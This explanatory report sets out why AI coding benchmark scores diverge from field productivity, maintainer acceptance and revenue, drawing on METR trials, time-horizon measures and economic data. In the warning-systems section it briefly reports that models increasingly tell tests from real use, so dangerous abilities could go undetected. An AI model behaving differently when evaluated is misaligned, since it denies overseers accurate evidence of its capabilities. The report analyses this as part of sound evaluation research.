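# Benchmark gains versus field productivity and revenue as divergent AI signals

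## What the signals are and how they can part

Researchers, companies and governments measure the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) in several ways. They track how many test problems a model solves, how much people produce when they work with AI, how much a whole economy produces per hour, and how much customers pay for AI services. In 2025, two of these measurements, both of programming, gave very different results.

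METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming work with little supervision, reached success rates of 70 to 75 percent that year on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test made up of real problems from open-source software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which METR staff studied skilled programmers working on their own projects. The programmers took 19 percent longer over a task when they could use AI tools. Either number alone would have given a badly incomplete view of what AI could do for a programmer.

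### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. Programming benchmarks usually use an automated grader, which scores an answer by running tests on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how this works in SWE-bench Verified. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code from before a human fixed the bug, then writes its own fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass.

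A field trial is an experiment on people doing their real work, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI rather than to earlier differences between the groups. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several such trials. In one, at the University of California, Los Angeles, 238 physicians worked either as usual or with one of two AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. One scribe cut the time physicians spent on a note by 9.5 percent compared with usual practice, while the other made no statistically significant difference.

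Uplift is the change in what people achieve, or how fast, that access to AI causes. Becker and colleagues express it as a change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −0.5 means that the work takes half as long, 0 means no difference, and 1 means that it takes twice as long. People with access to a tool may not always use it. The physicians in Los Angeles used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so an average over all visits can understate a scribe's effect in the visits where it is used.

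Two further terms concern money. Capital spending is money that companies spend on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centers. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, or, as You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put it, "recent revenue extrapolated to an annual rate". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own formula, which Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains:

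run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × subscription fees for one month

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. The company recorded $16.956 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended a month earlier, or about $68 billion when multiplied by four. For the first nine months of the year it recorded $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These figures are consistent, because when sales grow this fast, a shorter and later window gives a larger annual number.

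### The chain from score to revenue

The signals form a chain: model score, accepted task, worker's output, firm's results, national productivity, revenue. Part of a gain can be lost at every step. Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that reaches the next. Suppose writing code takes up a third of a programmer's working day, and AI halves that time. The day's work then takes one sixth less time, so the pass-through from coding time to the whole job is one third.

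Model scores are the quickest of these signals to produce. Developers usually publish them on the day they release a model, and outside groups run their own tests. Speed is a large part of the appeal. METR points out that automated tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer.

An accepted task is work that the person responsible for a project would accept without changes. In software, it is usually a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews before merging it into the project. Someone has to read each one, so the signal takes a lot of work to collect. METR's staff reviewed 15 pull requests by hand for its 2025 comparison of test results with human judgment. Such figures come from single studies and are not published on a regular schedule.

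A worker's output is what one person completes in a given time, measured for instance in hours per task or pull requests per week. Field trials are the best source, but they take months, and academic groups, nonprofits and companies run them at irregular intervals. METR started a second programming trial in August 2025 and first reported on its progress in February 2026 (METR, 2026). AI companies often release a new generation of models in less time.

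A firm's results are its sales, costs and profit. Listed companies publish them every quarter, some weeks after the quarter ends. The accounts cover the whole business and have no line for what AI added, so economists have to estimate it from surveys or by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not.

National productivity is output per hour of work across the economy. In the United States the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's agency for labor data, publishes it quarterly. The figure for July to September 2026 came out on November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended: a rise of 3.6 percent at an annual rate, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Measured against the same quarter a year earlier the rise was smaller, as the title of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*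 indicates. First figures are also provisional, and the agency later replaces them in releases such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Second Quarter 2026, Revised*. Detail by industry takes far longer. Results for 2025 appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* in November 2026, almost eleven months after the year had ended. (Total factor productivity compares output with all the inputs to production, machines and software included, and not with hours of work alone.)

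Revenue, the last link, is what customers pay AI companies. Companies that report to investors publish recorded revenue quarterly and run-rate figures whenever they choose. Anthropic's figure for the end of October was public by November 10. Revenue is the signal furthest from the model's abilities, but it is not the last to arrive, because customers can pay for a tool long before anyone has established how much it helped them.

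Capital spending is separate from the chain and reflects what companies expect to sell in later years. It too becomes public quickly. By October 30, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) had added up the third-quarter spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

A leading signal moves before the thing one wants to know about, and a lagging signal moves after it. The same signal can be either, depending on the question. Capital spending is a leading signal of how much computing power AI companies will have in two years, but a lagging signal of when investors became convinced that AI would be profitable.

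### Three readings of a gap

When two signals diverge, one of them may be wrong. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians using AI scribes, 86.5 percent of whom believed their documentation time had fallen. Their beliefs had no statistical relationship to the actual change in that time.

Both may also be right about different things. In a trial of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, people with the tool finished a small, self-contained exercise 56 percent faster. The programmers in METR's trial were slower with AI, but they were working in large projects they already knew well.

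Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk to software engineers, considers the 2025 contrast between benchmark gains and field productivity by asking what each measurement rewards. A grader that runs tests gives credit for code that works, but a maintainer also wants documentation, new tests and a readable style.

Finally, one signal may be late. Lobentanzer describes a study of 332 physicians in which the share who used an AI scribe rose from 15 to 50 percent in eight weeks, while the share of notes that came from the scribe rose only from 5 to 15 percent. The change therefore showed up in the count of users well before it showed up in the count of notes. That delay came from people's habits. Delays can also come from the statistics, as with the industry figures that take most of a year to appear, and these are easier to handle because the publication date is known.

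Different checks separate the three cases. If one signal is wrong, measuring the same quantity better should close the gap, but better measurement won't close it if the signals measure different quantities. If one signal lags the other, the gap will close on its own, but nobody can be sure of that in advance, and it is easy to claim that an effect is delayed when it will never come.

Real gaps tend to mix these causes, as the 2025 contrast did. A score of 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified correctly measured the share of tasks whose tests the agent's code passed. The error was to read it as the share of real programming problems that AI could finish, which METR thought unlikely to be anywhere near that high. The trial could be misread in the other direction. Becker and colleagues warned that their result came from experienced people in mature projects and did not imply that AI tools were useless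 elsewhere. They also expected that more reliable systems could speed up the same programmers in the same setting, so part of the gap may have been temporary.

### What a gap does to a warning system

The designers of a warning system choose a signal, set a level that counts as dangerous, and decide in advance what to do if the signal crosses that level. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 AI companies that published or updated plans of this sort, called safety frameworks, in 2025. As an example of a warning that led to action, they report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards that year because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.

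Such a system can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The designers' choice of signal matters mainly when the signals disagree. If test scores run ahead of what people can do with AI in practice, a threshold on scores gives early warnings, some of them false, while a threshold on practical results gives fewer false alarms but may be crossed only after the harm has begun. Scores can also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

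A calculation with invented numbers shows that watching both signals does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a system based on scores misses 5 percent of real dangers and raises an alarm in 40 percent of harmless cases, while a system based on field results misses 40 percent and raises an alarm in 5 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Dangers missed | False alarms in harmless cases |
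|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 5% | 40% |
| Field results alone | 40% | 5% |
| Either signal is enough | 2% | 43% |
| Both signals must agree | 43% | 2% |

Combining the signals trades misses for false alarms, or the reverse. The best rule for combining them therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which varies by danger. Knowing why the signals disagree helps more than combining them, because a wrong signal should get less weight, while one that is only late may still be the right basis for the threshold if the danger grows slowly.

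### The gap in late 2026

The table gives the latest available figure for each link. For firms, the nearest substitute is a count of large customers, which shows what firms pay for AI, not what they gain from it. Outside the chain, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the capital spending of five technology companies at up to $828 billion for 2026.

| Link | Figure | Date |
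|---|---|---|
| Model score | Agents reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour (Bengio and colleagues) | February 2026 |
| Accepted task | None of 15 reviewed pull requests by an AI agent was fit to merge as it stood (METR) | August 2025 |
| Worker's output | No dependable figure: the organization that ran the second programming trial considers its data unreliable (METR) | February 2026 |
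| Firm's results | More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, up from more than 950 a year earlier (Ehsan) | September 2026 |
| National productivity | US output per hour up 2.1 percent in a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Revenue | Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic: $105 billion (You and Bye) | August 2026 |

The first three rows are the oldest and describe models that AI companies have since replaced with considerably stronger ones.

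## Why benchmark scores overstate usable work

The first gap between benchmark scores and usable work arises because maintainers would not merge some patches (sets of edits to a project's code) that pass a benchmark's tests. METR measured this gap in August 2025 and again, with a better design, in March 2026. Other researchers have studied how people word their requests, how long the tasks are, and how AI does on work that clients paid for.

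### What a coding test covers

Each task in SWE-bench Verified starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The agent cannot see the tests used to score its patch, and the patch must pass all of them to count as a success.

One issue that METR used in 2025 came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library that needed a function to extract part of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author wrote 26 tests for the function. The tests run it on inputs such as an empty text, a row of emoji and a Hindi word, and compare each result with the right answer, which is a fairly good check of whether the function works.

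The tests do not check the documentation, style or new tests that a maintainer also wants. They catch only some damage to other code, because the project's older tests cover only part of what the code does.

The way developers train models probably widens the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This is easiest when a program can score the attempts. A researcher at METR points out that any task with an automated grader can therefore become training material. A benchmark that doesn't overstate real performance would need more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use in training, and such tasks are hard to produce.

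### What reviewers made of the patches

For its August 2025 study, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues came from the trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. Human programmers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the human-written tests in 38 percent of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points.

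None of the 15 pull requests that METR's staff then reviewed was fit to merge, though four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had an error in its core function that the tests had not caught. The core function was wrong in all 11 that had failed the tests, but they had the other faults about as often. In this small sample, passing the tests was almost no guide to the quality of a pull request's own tests, documentation or formatting.

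METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request fit to merge, about a third of the time a human had taken on the whole issue. The average for all 15 pull requests was 42 minutes. A programmer who needs 42 minutes to finish the agent's draft, where the original author took 78, has gained something, so neither the 38 percent nor the zero is a good measure of what the agent's work was worth. But the estimate leaves out the time spent instructing the agent and waiting for it. It is also rough, because the staff had the human solution beside them and did not know the projects as well as their maintainers do.

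In March 2026 METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written the code, which came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Most of the pull requests had passed the automated grader. METR added 31 that had failed, to check whether the grader was rejecting good work, and found an acceptable patch for only one of the 27 issues they addressed.

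Reviewers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so METR needed a baseline. It gave the maintainers 47 human patches that these projects had in fact merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

adjusted acceptance = share of issues with an accepted patch ÷ 0.68

METR published the average gap between the grader's pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate both with and without this adjustment. The raw gap is 35 points, and the adjusted gap is 24. Together they imply that about 58 percent of the agents' patches passed the grader and that maintainers would have merged about 23 percent, which the adjustment raises to 34 percent (23 divided by 0.68). Even after this allowance for strict reviewers, maintainers would have rejected somewhat less than half of the patches that passed the tests.

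The 68 percent baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so sampling error puts the true rate anywhere between about 55 and 81 percent. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be 16 points at 55 percent and 30 points at 81 percent. Some reviewers may also have recognized the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap look too large. The adjustment assumes that reviewers judge AI code as strictly as human code. None of these problems is large enough to eliminate the gap.

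METR notes that each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not present the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Some conditions favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 study. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

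The human fixes in this sample were also small, changing about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, where none of the agent's work was fit to merge. The two studies used different reviewers and models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the expectation that a larger change is more likely to contain mistakes.

### How people word their requests

Both METR studies gave the agents carefully written issues, but people who use coding agents at work write much less. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from a public collection of sessions between developers and agents. In 88 percent of them, the developer only named the problem, sometimes with a link or a date. Only 7 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, gave so little detail.

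The researchers then took 381 tasks from the two benchmarks and used a language model to cut and reword them until they resembled the real requests. The code and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted both versions, and their success rates were 6.4 percentage points lower on average on the reworded tasks. The drop was about 9 points for bug fixes and under 4 for new features. The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second.

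Kim and colleagues also added pieces of information back one at a time. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do raised success by 8 points. For new features, explaining why the feature was wanted raised it by up to 7. Instructions for reproducing a bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference, although the formal issue reports in benchmarks often include them. A casual tone did little harm.

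These losses come on top of those in review, because RealSWE still counts a patch as successful when it passes the tests. We can't simply add the 6 points to METR's 24, since the models and tasks differ. The seven models did not include a flagship from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and a stronger model might be better at guessing what a terse user wants. The results give no sign of that so far, as the best of the seven, DeepSeek V4 Pro, lost 8 points and the weakest, MiniMax M3, lost 4. In practice, though, a user who gets the wrong fix can send a second message, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

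### The time horizon

A percentage score on a benchmark doesn't show how long its tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes measuring a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that links its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

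ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h ÷ t)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50 percent time horizon and b a number for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half. Suppose h is five hours and b is 0.6 (an invented value). The length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is then only about one hour. A company that needs 98 percent reliability would have to look at much shorter tasks still, and METR's suite is too small to measure horizons at that level.

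A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the human times come from people new to the code, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers.

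Witkin, a critic of the measure, considers that last problem fatal. In *Against the METR graph* he points out that METR had about three human completion times per task, from people recruited largely through its staff's contacts and paid by the hour. On issues from METR's own code, its staff were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. If the same ratio held everywhere, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours for someone who knows the project. He also objects that the tasks have clear goals, can still be completed after a single mistake, and rarely involve other people. When Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", no model of the time exceeded a 30 percent success rate on the messier half.

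METR usually replies that the trend matters more than the level, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. Witkin answers that the error may be larger for long tasks, where expertise saves the most time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this dispute by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so not every flaw makes the models look better. The analysis could not rule out that stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which would bias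 the trend.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

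By early 2026, METR's suite was running out of tasks long enough to test the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder attributes the wide interval to the suite having only five tasks of 16 hours or longer out of 228. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

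| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval where known) | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 1 hour | April 2025 | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) | December 2025 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | February 2026 | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours, too long for the old suite to measure | May 2026 | The Decoder |
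| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | November 2026 | Faisal |

METR changed its suite twice over this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the growth is far larger than the errors that critics have found. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours, about a working week. Someone who dismissed the measure because its tasks were unrealistic would have missed a real and very fast change in what models can do on tasks of this kind.

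### Benchmarks made from paid work

Some benchmarks use human judges instead of an automated grader. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks from their own work, and other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's result with a human's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round. Judges preferred its work or called a tie in just under 48 percent of comparisons, close to parity with the human experts.

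A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, with very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animations, architectural plans and small video games. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in the first round met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

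Both benchmarks use human judges and work of real economic value, so the difference in scores must come largely from the tasks. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average and comes with clear instructions and the necessary files. The freelance projects averaged almost 29 hours, and many required several types of files that had to fit together. One faulty part can make a whole project unacceptable. These first scores are more than a year old, and the models tested are now obsolete.

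The choice of occupations also matters. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few. Its own benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Weighting by economic output suits questions about the whole labor market, while the paper's selection is better for finding where AI will matter first.

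The most recent results come from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background themselves and use the same sort of tools as the staff. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on a round with newer models. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although two of them led its overall index of AI capabilities.

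The results cover only eleven tasks at one research group, but they show that measured performance depends heavily on how success is defined. An article that meets two thirds of an editor's criteria is a useful draft, but it still needs editing before publication.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

METR's March 2026 study compared trends across several generations of models. The automated score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance by maintainers, which would mean the gap was widening, but the standard error of 5.5 points was too large for the difference to meet the usual threshold of statistical significance. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. The study is good evidence that a gap existed, but very weak evidence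 about whether it was widening or narrowing.

Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests were now rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. Models seem to get better first at writing code that works, and only later at writing code that maintainers accept. GPT-5 fits this pattern less well, because its code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

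No score can exceed 100 percent, so once models pass nearly every test in a benchmark, any further gain in acceptance narrows the gap between test scores and acceptance rates. Benchmark makers then move on to harder tasks, where the gap can widen again. A narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified would therefore be weak evidence about work that takes a week.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is growing for longer work. It compares time horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam used estimates converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, rather than horizons METR had measured for these models. Any error in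 the conversion affects the ratios, although it would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

The gap will probably close first on maintainers' requirements that a program can check, such as formatting and test coverage, because developers can train models against them. METR's 2025 study raised the possibility that language models could grade more subjective qualities, such as clear documentation, well enough to be used in training. If they can, the quality problems in today's patches may be temporary.

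AI progress is slower on work whose quality nobody can judge quickly. METR's November 2026 tests included such tasks, Newsroom America reports. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

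## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers

A draft that no maintainer would merge can still save a programmer time if correcting it is quicker than writing the code from scratch. Testing this requires timing people at work with and without AI. METR did so in a trial between February and June 2025, and participants took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI. Much stronger tools have since replaced the ones they used, so that figure is out of date. The trial also compared participants' measured speed with how fast they expected to be and how fast they felt they had been, and that comparison has aged much better.

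### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes). The projects were about ten years old on average and had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

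Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, and split larger jobs into pieces of up to two hours where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not create an apparent gain by splitting one job into several smaller ones.

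On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat window and an agent that can search a project, edit files and run commands. They mainly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, the developers could not use generative AI but could still use search engines.

The developers usually recorded their screens. They also noted how long they worked on each task before submitting it for review, and how long they spent on changes the reviewer requested. Time spent waiting for review did not count. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and a task took two hours on average.

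### From 34 percent to 19 percent

METR's measure, S, is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus 1. The observed averages give a slowdown of 34 percent. This figure makes AI look worse than it was, because the tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI happened to be somewhat harder. Before the flip, developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others, a difference that can easily arise by chance.

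Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression that in effect compares tasks with similar forecasts:

ln T = α + β × A + δ × ln F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was not. ε is the variation that F and A do not explain. β is the effect of allowing AI, and S = e^β − 1 converts it into a percentage change in task time. A β of about 0.17 gives the published 19 percent slowdown.

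By a rough calculation, the difference in task difficulty explains most of the drop from 34 percent. By the developers' forecasts, the AI-allowed tasks were 1.09 times as long as the others (116 ÷ 106). Adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to about 22 percent (1.34 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 1.22). The remaining three points probably come from the use of logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very long tasks.

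METR gives a confidence interval from +2 to +39 percent, so the data are compatible with almost no slowdown or with one twice as large as the estimate. They are hard to reconcile with a substantial speed-up for these developers on these tasks with early-2025 tools.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. After the trial, they believed the reduction had been 20 percent. METR also described the trial's design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts, but their forecasts were even further off. The table applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

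| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measurement | +19% | 119 minutes |

The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is better established than the slowdown itself. Even the most favorable end of the confidence interval, a slowdown of 2 percent, is 22 points away from what the developers believed afterwards. METR considered making the overestimate its headline for this reason, and expected it to hold in more settings than the 19 percent slowdown would, but decided that this would play down a slowdown it had measured.

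The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since they were no slower with it on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. Their time records were reliable too. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24 percent according to the developers' own records and 25 percent according to the length of the recordings. But neither they nor anyone else could observe how long the same task would have taken without AI.

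Developers can also underestimate how much AI tools help them. In the GitHub Copilot trial reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), the group with the tool needed 56 percent less time, but participants estimated the effect at only 35 percent on average. Those without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, gave about the same estimate as those who had used it. METR's developers likewise changed their minds very little after weeks of work. In both trials, people's estimates seem to have depended more on what they already believed about the tool than on their experience using it.

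The developers' two figures in METR's trial are not perfectly comparable, because they made forecasts for individual tasks but gave the later figure for all the tasks together. That could explain a few points of difference, but hardly a gap of 39. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence of the actual savings, and researchers cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount, because even the direction of the error varies.

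### Where the time went

METR had people label 143 hours of screen recordings, 29 percent of all the time worked, by what the developer was doing in steps of about ten seconds. After removing faulty recordings and those that showed cheating, Becker and colleagues analyzed 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code, reading and searching for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and their screens were idle somewhat more often.

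Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of working time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took another 4 percent. When a task takes 19 percent longer, the extra time is about 16 percent of the total. Checking, cleanup and waiting add up to 13 percent, but the developers also saved time on writing and searching, so prompting, idle time and other losses must have added considerable time too. These shares are only a rough guide to the whole trial because the team labeled shorter recordings first.

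Becker and colleagues then considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. The trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

Over-optimism about AI is the first of the five causes supported by evidence. The developers were free to work without AI on any task. If they had judged its effect correctly, they would have stopped using it wherever it slowed them down, and allowing it could not have made them much slower overall. They kept using it because they thought it was helping.

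They also knew their projects very well. AI slowed them more on familiar types of task and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. An expert who already knows which lines to change gains little from a tool that can find them. They did find AI useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) for the first time, thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI.

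The size and complexity of the projects made the work harder for the AI. Developers described agents that edited unrelated parts of a file or made odd changes elsewhere, which they had to find and undo. One developer thought the AI had introduced as many errors as it fixed in a large restructuring of code.

Even apart from project size, the AI output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the suggestions they received in Cursor, and the rejected ones still took time to read and often to test. All the developers reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56 percent said they often made major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and solved it by hand.

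Finally, much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down. A line of code may look pointless but be needed to handle an old data format. An experienced maintainer remembers this but has to explain it to an AI model, and that can take longer than making the change.

Three of these causes (familiarity, project size and unwritten knowledge) relate to the kind of work METR chose. They are reasons to expect better results from AI tools in small new projects or in code the programmer has never seen.

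The evidence on the ten unsettled causes is mixed. For example, developers wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have taken longer because they did more. But the increase was not statistically significant, longer code is not necessarily better, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others. They may also have given up speed for comfort. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial. The developers also rarely used expensive methods, such as having an AI attempt a task many times and keeping the best result, so the trial does not show what those methods could have achieved.

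The six causes that Becker and colleagues consider unlikely are mostly possible faults in the experiment:

| Possible cause | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar editor | Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24 percent slower with it |
| Cheating, or not using AI when allowed | Three of 54 recordings of tasks without AI showed AI use; developers used no AI in 16 percent of recorded tasks that allowed it |
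| Unfinished tasks | Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were 21 percent slower with AI |
| Faulty time measure | Extreme assumptions about missing review times gave slowdowns of 14 and 23 percent |
| Choice of statistical method | Four other methods gave similar results |
| Outdated models | Most developers used models that were among the best at the time |

### Objections to the result

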